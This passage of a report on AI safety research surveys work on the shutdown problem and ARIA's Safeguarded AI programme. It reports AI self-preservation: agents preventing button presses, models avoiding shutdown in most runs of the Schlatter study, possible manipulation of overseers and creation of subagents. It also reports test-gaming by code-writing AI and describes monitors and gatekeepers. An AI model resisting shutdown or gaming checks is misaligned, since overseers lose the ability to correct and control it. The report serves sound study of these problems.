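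CAIS wanted its fellows to write papers and other philosophers to see the subject as part of their own field. PIBBSS, by contrast, had worried that its fellows' preference for academic papers slowed discussion. CAIS reports that its fellows produced eighteen papers and organised workshops. Guest speakers included established philosophers such as Peter Railton, Shelly Kagan and Lara Buchak.

Two of this programme's shutdown proposals were published in a journal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the final goal of being shut down and making useful work the means to it. If such an agent escapes control, it switches itself off, so its goal also works as a tripwire. The proposal deliberately drops the requirement that the agent should not want to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Goldstein and Robinson concede that the agent might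 manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, kept the original requirement. His February 2023 draft, "There are No Coherence Theorems", disputes the common claim that an agent whose preferences break the usual axioms must sooner or later choose something worse by its own standards. He released a draft on shutdown that October.

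### Three theorems

The journal version, *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024), drops the requirement about what the agent builds and keeps the other four. Thornley considers shutdown more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one. He uses the problem to argue for "constructive decision theory", in which philosophers would study how to build agents that decide well.

The first theorem concerns a moment when the agent can influence the button. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six conditions:

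- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It likes a higher chance of something better.
- It does not mind when probability moves between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

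If such an agent prefers what it expects without a button press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. Suppose it values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 4, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 7. Tampering that cuts the chance to one in ten has an expected value of 9.4, since under the last condition the agent attaches no value, positive or negative, to the tampering itself.

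An agent could escape this result if it had no preference between operation and shutdown. The second theorem shows that this is unlikely for an agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A slight improvement to either option ends exact indifference, so an agent that is indifferent between shutdown and a day's work worth 4 will prefer a day's work worth 4.1 to shutdown. An agent competent enough to distinguish many outcomes will therefore almost always have a reason to interfere with the button. The third theorem shows that the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button.

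### Leaving out some preferences

Thornley's solution gives up completeness. He first called it the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, and he explains in *The Shutdown Problem* that it began as an entry to the AI Alignment Awards contest. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything the agent does until it stops. Thornley now calls this condition POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories.

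For example, an assistant writing a legal brief scored from 0 to 10 might be able to stop early and deliver a 3 or a 1, or stop late and deliver a 9 or a 7. Under POST, the assistant prefers the early 3 to the early 1 and the late 9 to the late 7, but has no preference between any early brief and any late one. This differs from indifference, because an assistant that was indifferent between the early 3 and each of the late briefs would also have to be indifferent between the 9 and the 7. Raising the late score from 9 to 10 doesn't make the assistant prefer the late brief to an early one, as it would if the assistant had been indifferent between them. The assistant sometimes picks the early stop and sometimes the late one, then does its best work for the length it has picked.

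An agent rarely chooses its shutdown time directly, but it can change the odds. Suppose an assistant has a 65% chance of stopping early and writing a brief that scores 3, and a 35% chance of stopping late and writing one that scores 9. Its expected score is 5.1. It could also spend time on a script that keeps it running. This would cut the chance of stopping early to 25%, but the assistant would have less time for the brief, which would score only 1 if it stopped early and 7 if it stopped late. The expected score rises to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes the script. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. It doesn't write the script, because the script lowers the score in both cases.

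POST alone does not imply this refusal, but *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) derives it by adding conditions on how the agent treats gambles. The paper also derives Neutrality+, a stronger principle under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the odds of each length. In the simplest version, the agent adds up its scores across the lengths. It would accept a change that lowered the early score from 3 to 2.5 and raised the late score from 9 to 10, because the total rises from 12 to 12.5. The agent can therefore still invest in the future, much as a person might if they were certain they could not change when they would die.

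### Training agents this way

To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators put an agent through the same task many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. For a run in which it collects a coin of value *c*, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* counts the earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, *i* is the number of the present run, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the best total possible at the chosen length. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of a longer run: a coin worth 2 in a short run earns as much as a coin worth 4 in a long one, if each is the best available. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, the first factor is 1 in the first run. In the second it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its choice and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so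 it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested this on simple learners in a gridworld, a small maze with coins and a button that delays shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which is 1 when it picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 when it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collects.

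With one standard training algorithm, agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 for usefulness. Agents trained on the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.74. A second algorithm gave similar results. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the gain in usefulness. Ordinary agents did better on the mazes they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly prevented overfitting.

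In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that a small language model trained on the ordinary reward chose to influence a human overseer in 91% of test cases, compared with 47% for one trained on the new reward. On 7 October they announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused their earlier language-model results. The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces those results with experiments on four larger models, which reason briefly before answering and receive the options in random order.

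The new training set has 2,048 prompts. In most of them, the model chooses between stronger and weaker work at an early or a late shutdown. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar tasks, the retrained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. A perfectly random chooser would average only about 0.90 on this test because the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

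A second test offered the models gambles, including the one about the script. The models had not been trained on gambles, so this test shows whether their lack of preference carries over to a new kind of choice. A follow-up used cases in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score only slightly. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown.

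| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

An agent that fully satisfied Thornley's principle would score zero in every column. The models learned to vary their choice of length, but on the main test they still gave something up to influence shutdown at least about two thirds of the time.

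Some of the improvement might be noise, since a model that answers more randomly drifts towards 50%. The researchers reply that two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which drift cannot explain, though Granite did so only narrowly. When influencing shutdown also lowered the expected score, the retrained models chose it in only 3% to 8% of answers, so they had not become careless in general. This is reasonable evidence of a real but modest effect. The small-gain test deserves less weight than the main one, because the team designed it after noticing that the effect was largest when the gains were small. In all these tests, the model picks from written options, and no actual shutdown is at stake.

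### Objections and replies

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead an agent into choices it will regret. Suppose the assistant holds the late brief that scores 9. It has no preference between this and the early 3, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the early 3 and the late 7, so it may swap again and end up with a 7 instead of its original 9. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written during the MATS programme in the summer of 2023, proves in reply that such an agent need not choose dominated strategies. For instance, it could refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up.

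A commenter on Petersen's post objected that an agent might avoid bad swaps by settling on a plan and sticking to it. It might then make sure that the button is pressed, or that it isn't, and stop its operators from changing this. A reply questioned whether the problem applies to Thornley's proposal. Thornley's principle forbids the agent to give up anything for control of the button, but it allows the agent to take control when this requires no sacrifice. Its protection therefore depends on how often the agent can interfere without a sacrifice.

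The machinery problem of 2015 also remains. In answer to a reader's question about subagents, a reply under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* conceded that POST gives no guarantee by itself: if creating subagents looks good enough at every trajectory length, the agent will create them. The reply added that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference, and that making a copy without it would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for. The agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. These are sensible reasons to expect less trouble, but they don't meet the fourth requirement. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown with causal diagrams and builds this requirement into its definition, counting a system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too.

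David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of arguments for existential risk, doubts that the theorems support the conclusions people draw from them. An agent in Thornley's model decides before anyone has asked it to stop. In Thorstad's view, a request to stop is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also dislike disobeying them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. He argues that showing a catastrophe would be hard to stop also requires showing that the agent would ignore an emphatic warning.

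Thornley intends his proposal as a failsafe for agents whose training has gone wrong, so he can't assume that they care about people's wishes. Thorstad accepts that training may leave an agent imperfectly aligned, but thinks such an agent is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. They disagree about how badly training is likely to fail, and theorems about preferences can't settle that question.

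Experiments on existing models don't settle the question either. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and points out that shutdown in this study would not have prevented any serious harm.

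He also objects that Thornley's solution can make agents less useful. Suppose a game lasts two steps and a button adds three more, which would let the agent collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that agents satisfying his principle can still be useful in that sense, which the team plans to test.

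Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that extends its run whenever the extra time is valuable will also do so when its operators want it to stop. The operators can grant more time themselves if they know it is worth having, so the loss is greatest when only the agent knows.

Training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may also be as hard as training it to have the right goals, in which case the failsafe would be no more reliable than the goal training it backs up. Thornley expects POST to be easier because the condition is simple and trainers can directly observe how long a run lasts. His team has not yet compared the two.

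### Journals, posts and students

The work's clearest success has been in peer review. *Philosophical Studies*, an established journal, published Thornley's theorems and the shutdown-seeking proposal in the same volume. That volume also included criticism, such as J. Dmitri Gallow's paper on whether agents with very different goals would all seek self-preservation, and Sven Neth's reply to the off-switch work of Stuart Russell's group. The gridworld experiments appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, so both philosophers and computer scientists have refereed parts of the proposal. However, *Philosophical Studies* was not wholly independent of the fellowship. CAIS credits its fellows with creating a special issue of the journal on AI safety, and lists the issue's editors as Cameron Kirk-Giannini, who worked on the fellowship's papers, and Dan Hendrycks, who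 directs CAIS.

Researchers outside the fellowship have also taken up the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person, and likewise argues for incomplete preferences. Nayebi (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, restated the five requirements from 2015 at a workshop on machine ethics.

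The case that this work had a senior author is weaker. The senior philosophers Railton, Kagan and Buchak spoke at the fellowship, but the main proposal is by Thornley, who is still building his reputation, partly on this question. Russell, a senior researcher, had worked on the problem earlier with his group, which proposed a different solution.

Thornley has held university posts throughout. His working papers of 2024 and 2025 list him at Oxford, and in December 2025 Thornley and colleagues give his affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was able to continue working on the shutdown problem when he moved, which shows that philosophers in this area can find academic jobs, but not that either university has a lasting post for the subject.

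The test on students has not been met. Cullen gives an Oxford address, and other co-authors work at University College London and Imperial College London, but neither the papers nor the fellowship's website identifies anyone who supervises a doctorate on the shutdown problem. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* thanks two training programmes, the Future Impact Group (FIG) and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, for helping to start the project. FIG offers postgraduates philosophy projects that take 5 to 10 hours a week. A student can contribute to a paper in that time, but needs a supervisor and a salary to spend three years on the problem.

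Open Philanthropy, which had also been MIRI's largest funder, paid for the fellowship. Of the five tests, the shutdown problem clearly passes only the one for peer review.

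## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, from its 2024 design to its 2026 revision

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, opened Safeguarded AI, a programme to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Its questions were close to those of the philosophers' fellowship, but it was much larger. ARIA put £59 million into it, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*.

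Safeguarded AI starts from program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein had left out of their agenda. It needs theory because a proof that a controller is safe has to refer to the world the controller acts on, and mathematicians have no common language for describing a power grid, the computers that run it and the people who use the electricity.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and usually goes by "davidad", designed the programme and became its first director. He published its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), in February 2024. Three months later, he and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made the general case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

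### The case for proofs

Companies mostly test a model before release by asking it a fixed set of questions and estimating how often the answers are unsafe, or by having skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both methods can find problems, but Dalrymple argues that finding none gives little assurance, because users may phrase requests in ways nobody tried or build the model into larger software. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

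Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports proof, since bridge engineers also rely on tests and safety margins.

Dalrymple wanted a stronger condition for deployment. Let I be the family of conditions that a system might plausibly start from, which may be infinite. Operators should deploy the system only if

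P(the outcome is unsafe | C) ≤ p, for every C in I

where p is a risk that society has agreed to accept. Tests check one case at a time, so they can't establish this for an infinite family. A proof can, provided that someone has written down how the world behaves and what counts as unsafe.

### From a model to a working controller

Experts first build a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and responds to the AI. Specially trained language models read papers and data and propose additions. People review each addition, much as programmers review changes to shared code.

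The experts and the people affected also agree on a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes in terms of the world model. In one of Dalrymple's examples, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

A training process then adapts a powerful AI model into a controller, the system that will act in the world. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. If the verifier finds a case in which the controller fails, that case goes back into training. If the search succeeds, it produces a proof certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program to check.

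Dalrymple calls the safeguard a gatekeeper because a controller goes into service only if its certificate passes. People have to trust the checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code, and the two documents the check assumes are correct, the world model and the specification. They don't have to understand the controller or trust the AI that found the proof.

This differs from Thornley's approach to the shutdown problem, which works only if training gives the agent the right preferences. A gatekeeper doesn't require a theory of the controller's preferences, because the proof covers the controller's behaviour whatever those preferences are. Corrigibility could still be part of a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing the 2015 corrigibility paper, give it as an example of a condition that would make a system safer without ensuring that it behaves safely.

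### An example: keeping the lights on

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide when to start and stop its reserve generators, and will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout. In a toy world model, the grid has *r* units of spare power, and a blackout happens when *r* reaches 0. Every five minutes under the proposed controller, the reserve has at most a 10% chance of falling by one unit, and otherwise rises by one unit. The exact chance depends on the weather and is unknown, so the model allows every value from 0 to 10%. Mathematicians use a set of probability distributions like this, called a credal set, when the evidence doesn't single one out.

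The certificate for this controller can be a function that scores the danger of each state:

V(r) = (1/9)^r

The score is 1 at a blackout and shrinks ninefold with each unit of reserve. The checker has to confirm that the expected score never rises. If the reserve falls with probability *q*, the expected score after one step is

q × 9V(r) + (1 − q) × V(r)/9

When *q* is 10%, this equals 0.9V(r) + 0.1V(r), which is V(r). For any smaller *q* it is less. A score that starts at V(r), is never negative and never rises on average has at most a V(r) chance of ever reaching 1, because a higher chance would push its average above its starting value. With five units in reserve, V(r) is 1/59,049, so the chance of a blackout is well below the limit and the gatekeeper admits the controller. With four units, V(r) is 1/6,561, which is too high.

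The proof covers every weather pattern the model allows, without simulation. But it doesn't show that the chance of a fall really is at most 10%. If the true figure is 20%, the chance of an eventual blackout from five units is (0.2/0.8)^5, or about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times what the operator agreed to. The certificate still passes, because it concerns only the model.

The proof also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a storm that cuts a cable or an attacker who falsifies the readings. And the specification may not capture what the operator cares about. If it rules out only blackouts of the whole grid, a controller could meet it by cutting off one district whenever demand rises.

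Real grids are much harder to handle. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple, concedes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She prefers neural certificates, where a second network learns a function that plays the role of V(r) and a small checker confirms that the function has the required properties. The search for the function can be long and opaque, since only the check needs to be reliable.

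### If the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the obvious objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and they give several replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, as the grid model does with its range of probabilities. The same method can handle people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict. The model lists the ways a person might act, without assigning probabilities to them, and the proof has to show that the system is safe in every case. The mathematics that Dalrymple and colleagues cite for this includes work by Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI had supported. But a cautious model can make the specification impossible to meet. If the grid model allowed the chance of a fall to be as high as 50%, no reserve would be large enough, because a reserve that is as likely to fall as to rise eventually runs out.

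Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple bound for errors that the model doesn't include. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model for *n* steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a day of 288 five-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 99.97%. The risk from model error alone could therefore be nearly 3 in 10,000, almost three times the grid operator's limit.

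The proof can't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. Part of the assurance therefore still rests on testing. The model's errors also need not be random. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm may work well until a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Something similar could happen with a world model. Training searches for controllers that do well in the model, and some may do well only because its errors make them look better than they are.

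Another, less convincing reply is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate world models to be possible. But an AI's knowledge of the world might take a form that people cannot read or audit. The AI also needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the controller might cause.

The best reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down and argue about it, but a weaker reason to trust a figure such as 1 in 59,049.

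The reliability of a guarantee depends partly on how the world model was built. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are at level 4. One system can combine several levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. If a bound on blackouts depends on how customers behave, it can be no more reliable than the model of those customers.

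While the system runs, a monitor also compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm when they disagree. Switching off the controller may be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the design includes a simpler backup controller. In one version, the verifier checks before every action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. These checks also depend on the world model, but they only need to cover a short period, so the model's errors have less time to build up.

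Dalrymple also avoided the worst of the problem by looking for systems that scientists already understand in principle, that people can measure in detail, and where small initial differences do not make forecasts unreliable. His leading candidates were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. The objection is much weaker for these systems, but it applies in full to the programme's largest ambition, which was to combine models of every process on which humanity's safety depends and have a network of safeguarded AI systems prevent all other AI systems from causing a catastrophe.

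### How ARIA funded the theory

An ARIA programme depends heavily on its programme director, who writes a thesis, invites comments on it, and then issues open calls for proposals to carry out its parts. Expert reviewers inside and outside the agency assess the applications, but the director leads the selection and has to justify it internally. ARIA judges the projects as a portfolio, so it may turn down a good proposal that duplicates another.

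The call for theorists, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), opened on 11 April 2024. Individuals, universities, companies and charities could apply, though ARIA preferred applicants based in the UK. ARIA planned to announce its choices on 10 July and sign contracts within the following eight weeks.

ARIA offered "up to £3.5M in total for the first year" and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, though the strand eventually had 22 projects. The often-quoted £3.5 million is only the first-year limit. ARIA estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, for which existing teams would have to reapply. At the planned number of awards, first-year funding would average at most £220,000 to £350,000 per project. That is far more than a PIBBSS fellowship provides, but two successive awards would still be shorter than most doctorates.

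Some features of the call suited unusual theory. ARIA was keen to have early-career researchers lead projects and to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time. Teams could change their problem if the original one turned out to be misconceived, after discussing this with the director. Applicants had to explain how their work differed from what they would have done anyway, which discouraged them from relabelling existing research.

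Each mathematical problem had to be plausibly critical to the strand's goal, a common language for world models, specifications, neural networks and proofs. ARIA wanted applicants to define success by formal criteria that could in principle be expressed in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. It was unlikely to fund approaches that fit badly with probability or causal models. One team would eventually write up the language in a dissertation-length document. ARIA compared the result it hoped for to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, on which modern databases rest.

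ARIA also planned to survey the participants twice a year about each other's work, to estimate each project's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining a team, taken over every possible order in which the team could assemble. The survey favours theorists whose results others in the programme can use over those who solve difficult problems that nobody else there needs solved.

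### The original plan and its budget

The 2024 plan had three technical areas, TA1 to TA3. TA1 would build the "scaffolding", the languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs. TA2 would use machine learning to help people write models, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass these checks. TA3 would try out the results in real industries.

Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) removed the formal subdivisions of TA2, which he already planned to fund at a single institution, and moved research on social questions, such as who sets the acceptable risk, into TA1. It also lowered the standard of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve strong guarantees for levels 8 to 10, but the revised plan accepted level 7. A level 7 verifier would cover every case if it ran forever, but when it stops, there is no way to tell how much it has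 missed.

The tools received more money and longer contracts than the theory. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the call for the backend software and user interface, lists £14.2 million for three to six teams. Their contracts would last 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. A separate notice from the same organisation lists £3.4 million for the first phase of the social research, lasting up to 18 months.

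| Original strand | Planned funding | After the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | £3.5m for the first year, about £1.9m for the second | Continues; call closed |
| TA1.2 Backend and TA1.3 Interface | £14.2m | Continue, with a larger scope |
| TA1.4 Social questions | £3.4m for the first phase | Continues; call closed |
| TA2 Machine learning | £18m | Cancelled |
| TA3 Applications | Part of the remaining budget | Renamed TA2, starting with cybersecurity |

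The amounts in the table add up to £41 million, which left £18 million of the £59 million for applications, later phases and any other costs. The theory strand's £5.4 million was about 9% of the £59 million.

### The bargain that the programme hoped for

Dalrymple thought a successful demonstration could change how governments and companies deal with each other. He modelled their situation as a game in which each player chooses between racing ahead with unrestricted AI and using the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In this game, the outcome depends on how long the restrictions have to last and what share of unrestricted AI's profit safeguarded systems can earn.

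If the restrictions last too long and bring too little benefit, the players do not want a deal. If the restrictions are shorter or more beneficial, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain from a deal but each player does better by breaking it. If the restrictions are shorter or more beneficial still, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by keeping to the deal as long as the others do.

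Dalrymple guessed that people expected about 30 years of research and 3% of the profit, which rules out a deal. He hoped the programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, enough for a stag hunt. He guessed that the real figures after a successful programme would be 10 years and 20%. These figures are rough, and the conclusion depends on his assumptions about how the players value risk and profit. They explain why he cared so much about commercial applications. A working grid controller would be useful by itself, but its larger purpose was to persuade people that safe AI could be profitable.

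Even a stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation. A player who doubts that the others will cooperate is safer racing, so the plan needed wide agreement that the technique worked and that rivals would use it.

### ARIA cancels the machine-learning strand

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call dated 2 April, opened the competition for the £18 million machine-learning award. The money would go to one non-profit with strong governance and security. In the first phase, ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

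ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications for the main award closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that each leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted the new organisation to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

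Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop the competition at once, and Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed. A conventional research council would probably have taken much longer to decide. Dalrymple's freedom as a director to fund unfamiliar theory also let him end a competition that teams had spent months preparing for.

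His reasoning is strongest for proof search and help with writing models, because AI companies want their systems to be good at mathematics and programming anyway. It is weaker for training controllers that a verifier can certify, because few of those companies' customers ask for this, so the companies may not develop this capability by default.

ARIA put the £18 million towards the tools instead. Dalrymple wanted them to be useful for more than physical control systems, such as for software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people could audit. He also thought they could help train AI. An AI that writes code to pass tests can exploit gaps in the tests, but a proof checker accepts the code only if it is correct in every case the specification covers. AI companies could therefore use the open-source tools to train better models, which would make the tools more useful.

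ARIA then dropped its planned second phase of applications in physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The demonstration made most sense if companies kept the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded that they had not. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. For one of them, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

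### A new director and a new thesis

Between the November interview and May 2026, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as programme director. Ammann had co-founded PIBBSS, co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and helped run Safeguarded AI since before its launch. ARIA announced that existing contracts, funding and objectives in TA1, which includes the theory projects, would not change.

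Ammann's May 2026 thesis starts from a more immediate problem, which is that AI systems now write software much faster than people can verify it. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants verification to speed up as much as programming has.

She also judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. This removes the main link between the demonstrations and Dalrymple's bargain. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, which requires no agreement because a power company can install a verified firewall whatever its competitors or other governments decide. But a firewall protects only one system from attack and does not restrain the powerful AI systems themselves, as gatekeepers everywhere would have done.

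Cybersecurity comes first partly because there is a precedent. In HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Such methods have not spread more widely because they require so much effort, which grows quickly with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

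The choice also makes the world-model problem easier. A program is a precise object, and its specification can describe what it does with a message without predicting the weather or customers' behaviour. A verified firewall therefore needs much less new theory about uncertainty than a verified grid does. Some of the problem remains, because attackers have broken verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware underneath, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

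ARIA closed applications for its first cybersecurity call on 1 July 2026 and had not named the winners when it opened another. It accepts proposals for the new call at any time and reviews them each quarter, according to the newer programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

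### What the changes mean for theorists

Ammann kept the theory strand's ambitious goal of a common language for systems that combine physical processes, software and neural networks. The language would have to cover such systems even when they have infinitely many states, and represent uncertainty that no single probability can express. Theorists who contribute to this language may now find more engineers to build on their work, because tool development has more funding and a wider scope.

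Their results will first have to prove useful in a narrower setting. In 2024, a theorist working on how an agent should reason about a world that contains it could argue that a gatekeeper for powerful AI would eventually need the answer. It is harder to argue that a firewall would need it. Ammann plans to move on to hardware, physical control systems and scientific models as the tools mature. The deeper questions become relevant again there, but the programme ends at the end of 2027.

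Theoretical research has so far continued after the pivot. MIRI ended its support for agent foundations after its leaders changed their estimate of how much time remained. Dalrymple made a similar update in 2025, but ARIA left the theorists' contracts unchanged while cancelling a strand with more than three times their planned budget. It helped that the theory supplied something the engineers needed.

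Under the original call's timetable, the second phase of theory funding ran only until September 2026. Ammann reported in May that TA1 had no money left to allocate, and she names no successor to the theory strand. Her thesis leaves open how to maintain the open-source tools after 2027 and whether to hold another call before then, which would fund applications.

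## Theories of agents inside the ARIA programme

Two of the 22 projects in Safeguarded AI's theory strand, TA1.1, are mainly about agents. Vanessa Kosoy studies how an agent should learn in a world too large for it to model, and Fernando Rosas studies what a simulated world must contain to test an agent properly. The other 20 supply languages and proof methods.

### The 22 projects

ARIA lists a leader and a host for almost every project. University researchers lead 16, and independent researchers or small organisations lead the other six. Oxford has three projects, University College London and Tallinn University of Technology have two each, and the University of Pisa has one. The table groups the projects by subject, based on their titles.

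| Subject | Projects | Led from universities | Led from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages for models and specifications | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Verification methods | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Theories of agents | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the titles name category theory or one of its constructions. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things such as functions, programs and physical processes combine. It suits a programme meant to join a model of a power grid to a model of the software that runs the grid. Sam Staton's project at Oxford, for example, applies it to probability. Other projects concern program semantics, the study of what programs mean mathematically. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, at the University of Kent, work on type systems for programs that make random choices. Mirco Giacobbe's verification project at Birmingham studies supermartingale certificates, the kind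 of proof used in the grid example to bound the chance of a blackout.

A few projects are hard to classify. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey are developing a logic for verified machine learning, which is both a language and a verification method. Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford has "AI agents" in its title, but it is about how to certify them. Moving it to the last row would bring that row to only three projects.

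ARIA wanted a common language for models and proofs. A gatekeeper doesn't need a theory of a controller's goals, so ARIA had little reason to look for specialists in agents. It says it brought together expertise in dynamical systems, imprecise probability, category theory, type theory and proof theory. Kosoy's project fits under imprecise probability, the study of credal sets like the one in the grid example.

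### Joining proofs together

Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers each lead one of the language projects, and their joint work is typical of the strand. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), they study how to prove that a large system is safe by checking its parts separately.

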